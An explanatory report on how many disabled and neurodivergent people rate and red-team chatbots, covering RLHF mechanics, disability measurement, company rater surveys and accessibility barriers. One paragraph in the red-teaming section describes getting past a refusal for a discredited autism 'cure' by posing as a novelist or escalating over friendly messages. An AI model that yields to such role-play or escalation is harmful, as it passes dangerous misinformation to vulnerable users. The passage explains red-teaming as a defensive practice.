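# Disabled and neurodivergent people among the raters and red-teamers of AI models

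## How do human raters and red-teamers shape a chatbot, and who counts as disabled or neurodivergent?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word by training on an enormous body of text. A model trained only this way makes a poor assistant, because it will continue an insult as readily as it answers a question. Companies therefore train their chatbots further on human judgments. Raters compare, score or label the model's answers. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the fault. Both groups influence how the finished chatbot talks and what it refuses. Disabled and neurodivergent people use these chatbots, but whether they are also among the raters and red-teamers is a separate question.

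### One comparison, from click to chatbot

Suppose a user writes that a doctor has just diagnosed them with ADHD, and asks how to tell their manager. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is a four-line script that the user could send as is. Answer B spends two paragraphs on sympathy before suggesting a talk with human resources. A rater reads both and picks A. The company stores that choice with the question and the two answers, and the record is one item of preference data.

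Designers usually train chatbots on such records through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks this method into four steps. Annotators (raters) rank outputs. The designers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same item, fit a reward model to the result, and use the reward model to tune the chatbot.

The reward model is a second neural network. It reads a question and an answer and returns one number, r, for how good the answer is. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It learns from the clicks, through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

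P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as 1 and 0. Suppose the rater chose A, but the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 38%, so the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to raise A's score and lower B's. After training on many thousands of choices, the network can score answers that no person has read.

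In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because the chatbot can otherwise start producing odd text that scores well but reads badly. The rater's click makes the chatbot slightly more likely to offer short scripts, and slightly less likely to offer sympathy, in conversations with everyone. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model, as Coyne notes, and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

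### One scale for everybody

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether each of the ten raters would pick A seven times out of ten, or seven always want the script and three always want the sympathy. In the first case, it makes sense to call A slightly better. In the second, the gap doesn't show that three raters consistently disagree with the other seven, whoever those three are.

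Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, write that developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label, filter out or down-weight the items on which raters disagree most, and end up with a single number that does not show the disagreement. They also doubt that all raters are answering the same question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another something the user can act on. Each rater would judge consistently over time, so retesting them would not reveal the difference.

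Some ratings are too inconsistent to reflect much of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts with similar meanings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by 15 points or more, and 27% of the annotators produced at least one such pair. This inconsistency makes any difference between disabled and non-disabled raters harder to detect.

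### Votes and agreement

When several people judge the same answer, designers often keep the majority's label. For example, suppose three raters each mark ten answers as condescending or fine. Ana and Ben both flag answers 1 and 2, and Chloe flags answers 1 to 5. A majority vote labels answers 1 and 2 condescending and the other eight fine, so Chloe's three extra flags are left out of the training data. The designers could instead store the share of raters who flagged each answer, which would be one third for answers 3, 4 and 5. Coyne argues that the share suits judgments about community standards, where the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion, and that a yes-or-no label is easier to defend for questions of fact.

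Ana and Chloe agree on seven answers out of ten. Some of that is luck. Ana flags 20% of the answers and Chloe 50%, so two people flagging at random at those rates would both flag 10% of answers (0.2 × 0.5) and both pass 40% (0.8 × 0.5). They would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

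Ana and Ben agree on everything, so their kappa is 1. Agreement at chance level gives a kappa of 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative kappa.

We can't tell from a kappa of 0.4 why two people differ. Chloe may be careless, or she may have heard that tone from strangers for years. How the designers should respond depends on what they think raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three views. If raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, Chloe is wrong wherever the designers would disagree with her. If raters supply evidence, she may know more about condescension than Ana and Ben do, and the designers have a reason to look for more people like her. If raters hold some authority as a sample of the public, the sample must be representative, and high agreement is not a sign of quality.

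### Red-teamers, and labels from AI

A red-teamer chooses a failure and looks for a way to make the chatbot produce it. A tester might ask for a discredited "cure" for autism, get a refusal, and then ask again while posing as a novelist doing research, or work up to the request over ten friendly messages. The tester records what worked and how bad the result was. Developers can then write a better reply and train the model on it, or pair the bad reply with a good one as preference data. They can also build a filter for similar requests and keep the attack as a test for the next version. Red-teaming doesn't help developers fix faults that no tester thinks to look for.

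People no longer supply all the labels. With AI feedback, a model compares two answers against a written set of principles, and its choice replaces the human rater's. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. Ghafouri and colleagues still list constitutional AI among the settings in which developers treat human judgments as ground truth.

### What counts as disability

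Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024), in *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, a paper for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, describe several competing ideas of disability. In the medical view, disability is a limitation in the person, to be diagnosed and cured. The social view is that the limitation comes from the person's surroundings, which should be changed. For many people, disability is also an identity, whether or not a doctor has confirmed it. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023) falls between the medical and social views, defining disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition, such as blindness, and a person's circumstances. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, give the example of someone with limited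 mobility who can take full part in a video call but cannot get into a building with stairs.

One way to count disabled people in a survey is to ask about functioning without using the word "disability". The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, in *Disability in the United States* (2025), uses six questions, on seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care, and communicating. The answers range from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all", and a person counts as disabled if they report at least "a lot of difficulty" with any of the six. The US Census Bureau also asks six questions, but it asks about running errands instead of communicating. Its questions take yes-or-no answers, and a person who answers "yes" to any of them counts as disabled.

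The other approach is to ask people whether they identify as disabled. Rennane and Morris asked, "Do you consider yourself to be a person with a disability?" British statisticians follow the Equality Act 2010, which defines a disabled person as someone with a physical or mental impairment that has substantial and long-term negative effects on normal daily activities.

Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from the majority's, as with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The word came from activists and is not a diagnosis. Neurodivergence overlaps with disability, but the two are not the same. An autistic adult who cannot work in a noisy office is disabled on most definitions. A dyslexic adult with a good spell-checker may not feel disabled, and could truthfully answer "no" to every question on either list of six. Most blind people are disabled but not neurodivergent. The question about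 remembering or concentrating will identify some people with ADHD, and the one about communicating will identify some autistic people, but neither list asks about reading or sensory overload. Diagnosis is also an unreliable way to decide who counts as neurodivergent. Aboulafia and colleagues report that the Autistic Self Advocacy Network counts people who worked out for themselves that they are autistic as equally part of the autistic community.

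### How far the share moves with the question

The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. National figures vary considerably. The main official ones come from the US Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026) and the UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Family Resources Survey* (2026). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Disability and Health Data Now* gives a much higher American figure, from a separate health survey. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the US Social Security Administration, recalculates the US share by adding people who had ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression, because US disability law has covered limits on bodily functions since 2008.

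| Population | Measure | Share disabled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2024 | Washington Group questions, adjusted to the world's age mix | 8.3% | Washington Group on Disability Statistics |
| US adults, 2023 | Washington Group questions | about 10% | Rennane and Morris |
| US, all ages, 2024 | Six census questions | 13.7% | Census Bureau |
| US adults, 2023 | Self-identification | about 18% | Rennane and Morris |
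| US adults, 2023 | Six census questions, online panel | nearly 20% | Rennane and Morris |
| UK, all ages, 2024–25 | Equality Act definition | 25% | DWP |
| US, ages 18–64, 2023 | Six census questions plus four conditions | roughly 27% | *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* |
| US adults, 2022 | Functional disability in a health survey | 28.7% | CDC |

Rennane and Morris provide the cleanest comparison because the same panel members answered all three sets of questions. Self-identification and the census questions give similar totals, but the two groups only partly overlap. Only 11.9% of adults both answered "yes" to a census question and called themselves disabled. Another 5.8% called themselves disabled but did not answer "yes" to a census question, and about 8% reported a difficulty without calling themselves disabled. In total, 26% met at least one of the two definitions.

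Estimates of how many people are disabled vary even when surveys ask the same questions. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* compared four US surveys that asked people aged 18 to 64 the same six census questions, and the disabled share ranged from 11.1% to 16.2%. These questions also miss some kinds of disability much more often than others. In *Counting everyone*, a study of 1,916 people who had reported a disability on at least one measure, the six questions missed 17.8% of those with a mental illness and 0.7% of those with a sensory disability.

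Campaigners noticed how much the wording of questions affects the number of people counted as disabled when the Census Bureau proposed to adopt graded answers with the Washington Group's cut-off. The *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023), a submission opposing the change, reports that in the bureau's test, 8% of people counted as disabled under the stricter measure, compared with 13% under the existing questions. Under a looser definition, which the bureau also tested but rejected, the figure was 32%. The bureau abandoned the plan after an outcry from researchers and activists.

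For a workforce such as raters, the share of working-age adults who are disabled is the more useful benchmark. In the UK it is 23%, up from 17% a decade earlier, compared with 12% of children and 45% of pensioners. Among disabled working-age adults in Britain, 46% report a mental health impairment, the most common type, and 40% report a mobility impairment. A company that checked its rating workforce would also have to use a benchmark based on the same question it asked its raters. If 12% of its American raters were disabled, that would be slightly above the share of adults counted as disabled by the Washington Group's questions, but only two-thirds of the share who call themselves disabled.

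Figures for neurodivergence are weaker, and surveys tend to cover one condition at a time. In *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, a chapter of England's 2023–24 national survey of mental health, Ridout, O'Shea and colleagues found that 13.9% of adults screened positive on a six-question test for ADHD. Only 5.8% thought they had ADHD, and 1.8% reported a professional diagnosis. A positive screen means that a full assessment would be worthwhile, so the true share is probably well below 13.9%, but it can't be determined from the diagnoses either.

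The prevalence of autism is even harder to estimate. The same survey published an estimate in November 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026. In the replacement chapter, *Autism spectrum disorder*, Toomse-Smith, Morris and colleagues explain that an analysis error had misclassified cases, and that assessments then proved to vary too much between interviewers to give a reliable figure. The survey's most recent usable estimates are from 2007 and 2014, at about one adult in a hundred.

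## How many disabled and neurodivergent people are among the raters and red-teamers?

Between 2022 and 2024, Anthropic and Google published counts of disabled people among their raters and red-teamers. The shares range from 8% to about 44%. Most of that gap probably comes from how the companies recruited people and what they asked them, so averaging the figures makes little sense. The newest count covers people who worked in January 2024, so we can't tell from these figures who rates chatbots in late 2026.

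### Anthropic's testers and raters

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 Americans to make its early chatbots say harmful things. Nearly all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Anthropic offered them a short survey with categories from the US census, and 115 people (35%) filled it in. Of those, 106 reported no disability. Four reported a mobility difficulty, and one person each reported a vision, cognitive or self-care difficulty. Two chose "other", and nobody reported a hearing difficulty.

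That makes nine disabled people, or 7.8% of those who answered. With a sample this small, a true share anywhere from about 4% to 14% could produce that result by chance. The 209 people who skipped the survey add even more uncertainty. If none of them was disabled, the share for the whole team was 2.8%, and if all of them were, it was 67%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share can't be determined from the survey.

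A head count is also a poor guide to who did the work. About 50 of the 324 team members carried out some 80% of the 38,961 attacks. If cognitive difficulties were as common in the whole team as among those who answered the survey, about three members had them, and more likely than not, none of the three was among the busiest 50. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether testers from different groups attacked the model differently.

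A much smaller group supplied most of Anthropic's preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that the company regularly sent its high-priority tasks to around 30 "select" workers. Twenty-eight answered the survey, and 25 of them reported no disability. One had a hearing difficulty, one a vision difficulty and one a mobility difficulty. Nobody reported a cognitive difficulty. Half of the select workers, about 15 people, came from Mechanical Turk and usually supplied 80–85% of the week's comparisons. The survey doesn't show whether any of the three disabled workers was among them.

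Bai and colleagues also give figures for 115 "general workers", who mainly did red-teaming. These match the red-team paper's figures on almost every line, including the 106 people with no disability. The two tables almost certainly describe the same people, so adding them together would count those people twice.

### Google's LaMDA and STAR

LaMDA was a Google chatbot model that predated ChatGPT. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports separate surveys of two groups. The first group, a mix of Google employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, talked with the model and sometimes deliberately tried to provoke unsafe statements. Among the 106 volunteers, 86% answered the optional survey, and 20 crowdworkers answered a slightly different one. Overall, 12% reported a disability. The second group, 116 crowdworkers, judged whether the model's replies were safe. In this group, 15%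 reported a disability, 7% preferred not to say, and Google listed the other 78% as "N/A", which could include both people who had no disability and people who left the question blank.

The highest figure comes from Google DeepMind. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) recruited 313 US residents, of whom 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 rated the resulting conversations, with some doing both. In a voluntary questionnaire, 45.7% reported no disability, and the status of another 10.5% is unknown. The remaining 43.8%, about 137 people, reported at least one disability. In overlapping categories, 32.6% reported anxiety, 16.3% depression, 16.0% difficulty with cognition, 12.5% with vision, 8.6% with mobility and 2.9% with hearing.

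The 43.8% is what remains after subtraction, and it may be slightly too high. Weidinger and colleagues report the same 10.5% as "unknown" for age, gender, ethnicity and religion, which suggests that about 33 people skipped the whole questionnaire. For those other questions, they also list people who preferred not to say. They list no such people for disability, so the 43.8% may include anyone who declined to answer only that question.

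| Group | Who answered | What the survey listed | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red team (Ganguli and colleagues) | 115 of 324 | Hearing, vision, cognitive, mobility and self-care difficulties; other | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| Anthropic select workers (Bai and colleagues) | 28 of about 30 | The same five difficulties | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| LaMDA conversations (Thoppilan and colleagues) | 86% of 106 volunteers, plus 20 crowdworkers | Medical, vision, hearing, motor, speech, mental health, cognitive, learning | 12% | 85% |
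| LaMDA safety ratings (Thoppilan and colleagues) | 116 people; response rate not given | Medical, vision, hearing, motor, mental health, cognitive | 15% | 78% ("N/A") |
| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | About 280 of 313 | Anxiety, depression, mental, cognition, communication, hearing, vision, mobility, physical or sensory, self-care | 43.8% (by subtraction) | 45.7% |

### Why the shares differ so much

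The increase in the table from 8% in 2022 to 44% two years later may not show progress, because the two lists of conditions differed. Anthropic's had no category for mental health, so a tester with severe anxiety and no other condition could choose "other" but might well have chosen "none". In STAR, anxiety was the most common specific condition. Its inclusion could account for much of the difference between the two totals, but the categories overlap, so it is impossible to say how much.

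Mental health can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is also wide for conditions on both lists. In Anthropic's red team, 0.9% reported vision difficulties and 0.9% reported cognitive difficulties, compared with 12.5% and 16.0% in STAR. The two surveys may have set different thresholds. The US census question on sight covers only *serious* difficulty seeing, even with glasses. If Anthropic copied that wording and Google DeepMind only listed labels, a short-sighted person could answer "no" to the first and tick "vision" on the second. The published STAR table gives no threshold for any category.

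The companies also recruited differently. Anthropic mostly took whoever was working on Mechanical Turk. LaMDA's conversation group included Google staff, and 44% of its members had a graduate or professional degree. Weidinger and colleagues tried to recruit an even spread of genders and ethnic groups. They set no target for the share of disabled people, but trying to reach people earlier projects had missed may have brought in more disabled people too.

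The sources also count people differently. Anthropic's red-team answers add up to 115, so each person appears once, under one heading, while STAR's participants could appear under several. Google removed names from the LaMDA surveys to protect privacy, so a volunteer who came to three sessions could be counted three times in the conversation group.

The closest benchmark for Anthropic's red team is the 11.1% to 16.2% of working-age Americans who count as disabled under the six census questions. The team's 7.8% is below that range, but its margin of error overlaps with it, and Anthropic's published list omits one of the six census topics, difficulty with errands. Disabled people were probably somewhat underrepresented among the testers who answered, but the data are too limited to say by how much. STAR's share is well above even the broadest American estimate, 28.7% from a government health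 survey. Without the exact wording of STAR's question, we can't tell whether disabled people were unusually common among its participants or the question was unusually broad.

### Autism, ADHD and dyslexia

None of the five published lists names autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The closest labels are "cognitive difficulty", "learning challenges" (in LaMDA's conversation group only) and "communication" (in STAR only). A dyslexic rater might choose "learning challenges" where it is offered, and otherwise "cognitive difficulty" or nothing, while an autistic rater has no obvious option.

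Such labels could miss many people with ADHD. As a rough comparison, 5.8% of adults in England's mental health survey thought they had ADHD. At that rate, six or seven of Anthropic's 115 would think so too, but only one reported a cognitive difficulty of any kind. Perhaps few people with ADHD did this work, or perhaps they did it but saw no reason to report a cognitive difficulty.

Academic researchers have asked about disability in more detail. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study of how disabled people and AI models judge ableist comments, recruited 170 disabled Americans. Of these, 46 (27%) were autistic, and 35 (21%) had a learning disability such as dyslexia. A further category, which 98 participants (58%) reported, combined attention deficit with emotional disturbance, so even this study has no separate figure for ADHD. More than half of the participants reported several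 disabilities. Because the study included only disabled people, these percentages don't show how common autistic raters are elsewhere, but they do show that people will answer a question that names the conditions.

*AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of sentences labelled for prejudice against autistic people, gives a rare count of neurodivergent raters. At least three of the nine undergraduate volunteers who labelled the sentences identified as neurodivergent. Some of the nine volunteered because they cared about the subject. Such a team is a poor guide to the people companies hire for general rating work.

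### Datasets that leave disability out

OpenAI surveyed its raters for two early papers, but neither reports how many were disabled. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says that the people who rate a model should include members of the groups it will affect, and reports the raters' gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The paper's demographic table covers the same five topics.

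OpenAI's list of protected classes for the project includes "physical or mental disability". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces the list in a discussion of whose values this kind of training passes on. Google likewise told raters, in its safety rules for LaMDA, to look for unjust treatment of disabled people. Developers commonly ask raters to judge content about disability without recording whether the raters are disabled.

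The clearest case is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. It holds 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to social media posts. The corpus records disability as the target of a post 4,719 times and distinguishes, among others, cognitive, neurological, physical and visual disabilities. It records the raters' age, education, political ideology, gender, income, race, religion and sexuality, but not whether they are disabled. Giorgi and colleagues wanted to know whether people are more sensitive to hate against their own group. They could test this for race or religion, but nobody can test it for disability with this corpus.

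PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, comes from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Its creators wanted variety and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the British and American samples, of 300 people each, had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. There was no quota for disability, so the number of disabled participants was left to chance. This was also true of the 530 people who returned two years later for a follow-up experiment.

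Reporting standards are unlikely to fill the gap soon. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details, and it matched the checked answers about as often as two human readers matched each other. Papers gave the source of their raters for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Reporting was worse for tasks where people judged a model's output than for those where they built a dataset. A checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022 brought no clear jump in quality.

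The audit can't show how many papers reported disability, because its five demographic items were age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Its recommendations for future papers list the same five, so researchers who followed them exactly would still leave out disability. One paper that Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce as an example of thorough reporting describes 14 raters by nationality, ethnicity, language, gender and age, but not disability.

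Disability is sensitive medical information, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues reasonably warn against pressing researchers to collect personal data they don't need. Researchers may also have collected information that their papers don't report. But a company could make the comparison internally and publish only totals, with small groups merged.

Companies now also collect feedback from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts this as a significant gain in diversity, since by January 2024 OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback. With so many users, some of those who respond are surely disabled. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the person who clicked it is disabled, so the larger pool makes disabled people's share harder to measure.

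### How many disabled raters a comparison needs

Suppose a company does ask, and wants to know whether disabled raters prefer different answers. It shows everyone the same pair of answers, one blunt and one gentle. Suppose that 50% of disabled people and 40% of non-disabled people would choose the blunt one. With equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

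The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual choices vary, and the denominator is the square of the gap. Halving the gap to five points would therefore require about four times as many people.

By the same reasoning, the smallest gap that could be reliably detected between two groups is roughly 2.8 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The figures below assume that each person makes one choice. The last two rows are hypothetical and apply the world's 16% disability rate, and a 1% rate of autism, to a dataset as large as PRISM.

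| Comparison | Disabled or autistic people | Comparison group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red team | 9 | 106 | 49 points |
| LaMDA safety raters | about 17 | about 90 | 37 points |
| STAR, cognition only | about 50 | about 143 | 23 points |
| STAR, any disability | about 137 | about 143 | 17 points |
| PRISM-sized dataset, disability | 240 | 1,260 | 10 points |
| PRISM-sized dataset, autism | 15 | 1,485 | 36 points |

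With Anthropic's numbers, only a very large difference, such as 50% against 99%, would have been detectable. Because the survey was anonymous, even that comparison was impossible. In a dataset the size of PRISM, adding one question about disability could be enough to detect a ten-point gap, but not for autistic people or any other group that makes up only 1% of participants.

Raters usually make many choices each, which reduces the number of people needed. If each rater judges 20 different pairs, and one person's answers are only weakly correlated with each other (0.1), each group needs about 56 people instead of 385. If the correlation is 0.5, each group needs about 202. Even at a correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 39 people however many pairs they judge, because the answers of a few prolific raters mostly reflect their own tastes. Three disabled people among Anthropic's select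 workers were too few to represent disabled people in general.

Finding enough disabled raters by chance is expensive. At the 7.8% rate in Anthropic's red team, a company would have to recruit about 4,900 raters to get 385 disabled ones. To get 385 autistic raters, at one adult in a hundred, it would need to recruit 38,500. Researchers who want such a comparison do better to recruit disabled people deliberately, as *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* did.

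## What keeps disabled people out of rating work, and what lets them in?

Disabled raters who are deliberately recruited still have to open the task, finish it in time and pass the quality checks. Accessibility researchers have studied these steps mainly on Mechanical Turk, where people fill in surveys, transcribe recordings and label images, and have hardly looked at people comparing chatbot answers. Chatbot rating uses similar web forms, deadlines and checks, so the same barriers probably exist there, but we can only guess how large they are.

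### Finding a task and opening it

In *Accessible Crowdwork?*, Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015) published the first formal study of disabled crowdworkers. They interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults. People with many kinds of disability were already doing this work, which offers flexible hours and needs no commute. But the way clients set up tasks unintentionally shut some people out and could harm disabled workers' reputations on the platform. According to an unsigned online summary of the study, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots can also stop a disabled person from opening an account at all.

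The tasks often fail basic accessibility rules. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automatic checker on 100 survey tasks from Mechanical Turk. Only two met the lowest level of the international guidelines for accessible web pages. In 93, form fields lacked proper labels. A sighted worker can see that the word "Gender" goes with the buttons next to it, but a screen reader, which reads the page aloud to a blind user, can't connect them without a proper label. On a chatbot comparison, the equivalent would be two buttons with no indication of which answer each one selects. In addition, 56 surveys had forms without a submit button, a problem for people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse.

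Swaminathan and colleagues then looked at 12 transcription tasks by hand. Five were impossible to complete with only a keyboard. One audio task gave all its instructions in a picture with no text alternative, so a blind worker who could easily have transcribed the recording had no way to learn what the client wanted.

A failed check doesn't prove that nobody could do the task, and these pages are nearly ten years old. The faults mostly affect blind people and people with motor impairments. Swaminathan and colleagues expected them to have little effect on anyone else, so fixing every label would do little for an autistic or dyslexic rater.

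### Time limits and pay per task

The best comparison of disabled and non-disabled workers is *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a survey of 1,097 Americans on Mechanical Turk, 181 of whom said they were disabled. Among those 181, 46% said they had trouble more often than "sometimes" with finding tasks they could do, and 40% had trouble that often with finishing on time. Disabled workers reported more trouble finishing on time than non-disabled workers did, by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen disabled worker would report more trouble than a randomly chosen non-disabled one about two times in three. The gap was wider, at 0.71 standard deviations, for needing another person's help.

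These gaps could be too small because the survey missed everyone who had already given up, or too large because of careless answers. Someone who ticks boxes at random has a good chance of ticking "disabled", so careless answers would make up a bigger share of the small disabled group than of the large non-disabled one. Rechkemmer and Yin removed people who finished in under a minute or answered more than once, but that would catch only some careless respondents.

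For *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers, then conducted a second survey and interviews. They found that the usual completion times and layouts often didn't allow for disability. Some workers said this made them anxious and occasionally depressed.

When pay is per task, people who work more slowly earn less per hour, even if there is no deadline. *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities* (Park, Bragg and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft study in which 30 disabled people were asked to try six small online tasks. One was to type out a short passage from a video with speech and sign language. It took blind and visually impaired participants 384 seconds on average, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants 155 seconds. At a flat dollar per passage,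 the first group would earn about $9 an hour and the second about $23. The groups had only nine and six members, so the exact ratio means little, but a fee that looks fair when the client's staff test the task can be poor pay for someone who needs longer.

Some neurodivergent annotators also face low pay. In *Understanding the experience of neurodivergent workers in image and text data annotation*, Garrison, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave three kinds of labelling task to ten neurodivergent people aged 18 to 30. They judged the participants' varied labels to be valuable to employers, but calculated that some participants would have earned less than the minimum wage on some tasks. Low pay matters more because 68% of the disabled workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey described Mechanical Turk as their full-time income, a much higher share than among the other respondents.

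### A rating screen for people with ADHD

In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Yotkov (2025) listed ways in which labelling work clashes with ADHD, such as long instructions to remember and no sense of how much time has passed, and built a rating page to reduce them. Seven people aged 18 to 25 who reported an ADHD diagnosis tried it. Each had five minutes to mark three answers to each of five everyday questions as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

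| Design feature | Target | Participants who met it |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 50 seconds or less per question | 6 of 7 |
| Visible countdown and progress bar | Finish within five minutes | 6 of 7 |
| Single page, no navigation | Few clicks away from the task | 7 of 7 |
| Guidelines always one click away | Open them at least once | 3 of 7 |
| Two-second wait before submitting | Under 30% of labels wrong | 1 of 7 |

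Yotkov counts three of the five targets as met. It is hard to credit the design for that, because nobody without ADHD took part and nobody tried an ordinary rating page for comparison. The seven participants might have finished 15 labels in five minutes on any reasonable screen. Their comments are more informative. Five of the seven felt rushed, although one of them still called the timer useful. Yotkov suggests letting people hide the timer.

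On average, participants' labels differed from the answer key 43% of the time. Random guessing would have differed 67% of the time, so they were clearly not guessing. But Yotkov, who does not have ADHD, wrote the key alone, and several participants were unsure what the labels meant. One wondered whether "helpful" meant factually correct or only helpful-sounding. The 43% therefore includes both mistakes and reasonable disagreement, and there is no way to separate them. A company that required 75% agreement with the key would have rejected all seven participants.

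### How a quality filter can remove a valid judgment

Companies have good reason to filter raters, because paid work attracts some people who click at random and add noise. Whether the filters also exclude disabled people depends on which signs the company treats as evidence of carelessness.

Google's DICES dataset is a fairly mild case. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, then removed 19 of the raters (15%) for low-quality work. The signs included suspiciously short working times and giving every conversation the same label. A short working time could mislead, since some blind people listen to their screen readers at very high speed and some people with ADHD decide quickly. People whose disability slows them down would pass the speed check easily. Giving every conversation the same label is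 stronger evidence of poor work, because in-house experts had rated over 40% of the conversations as benign and some of the others as extreme.

Filters based on agreement are riskier. When OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, it scored applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. In the earlier example, Chloe flagged more answers as condescending than Ana and Ben did and agreed with them on only seven out of ten, so a 75% agreement threshold would exclude her. Ana and Ben would then agree perfectly, and the company could easily conclude that its data had improved.

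The damage depends on how much of the test touches on disability. Suppose an applicant must match the answer key on at least 15 of 20 items. A careful person who matches it 95% of the time will almost always pass. Now suppose a disabled applicant is equally careful, but six of the items involve remarks about disability, and she sees those differently and matches the key on only 30% of them. Her expected score is:

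14 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.30 = 15.1

She fails about one time in three. With only one such item on the test, she would almost always pass.

OpenAI hired a second group of labellers without giving them the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened group did. Screening may therefore make little difference to ratings on average, but an average over all labellers could easily hide a difference among a small group of disabled labellers.

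Nobody appears to have measured how often such filters remove disabled raters. The DICES dataset includes the removed raters and their gender, ethnicity and age group, but it doesn't record disability. In the meantime, companies could show each rater a few items twice to distinguish random clicking from unusual but settled views. Raters who click at random will contradict themselves more often.

### Whether to tell the company

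A rater who needs more time may have to disclose a disability to get it. Many would rather not, and Rechkemmer and Yin list being able to keep a disability private as one of the attractions of online work.

Park and colleagues' Microsoft study is the most detailed source on what disabled people want before they share data. The 30 participants, recruited through a rehabilitation hospital in Atlanta, included nine people with physical disabilities, nine who were blind or visually impaired, six with hearing loss and six with ADHD, dyslexia or autism. Each spent 45 minutes in an interview and another 45 on trial tasks and a questionnaire. The tasks mostly involved photos and videos of the participants, which reveal more about a person than a choice between two chatbot answers does.

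Of the 30 participants, 24 were open to contributing data if it would help them or other disabled people, and 14 would do it unpaid. Several worried about companies that recruit one or two disabled people for show. Money was an incentive for 19, but some feared it would push people in financial difficulty to share more than they wanted to.

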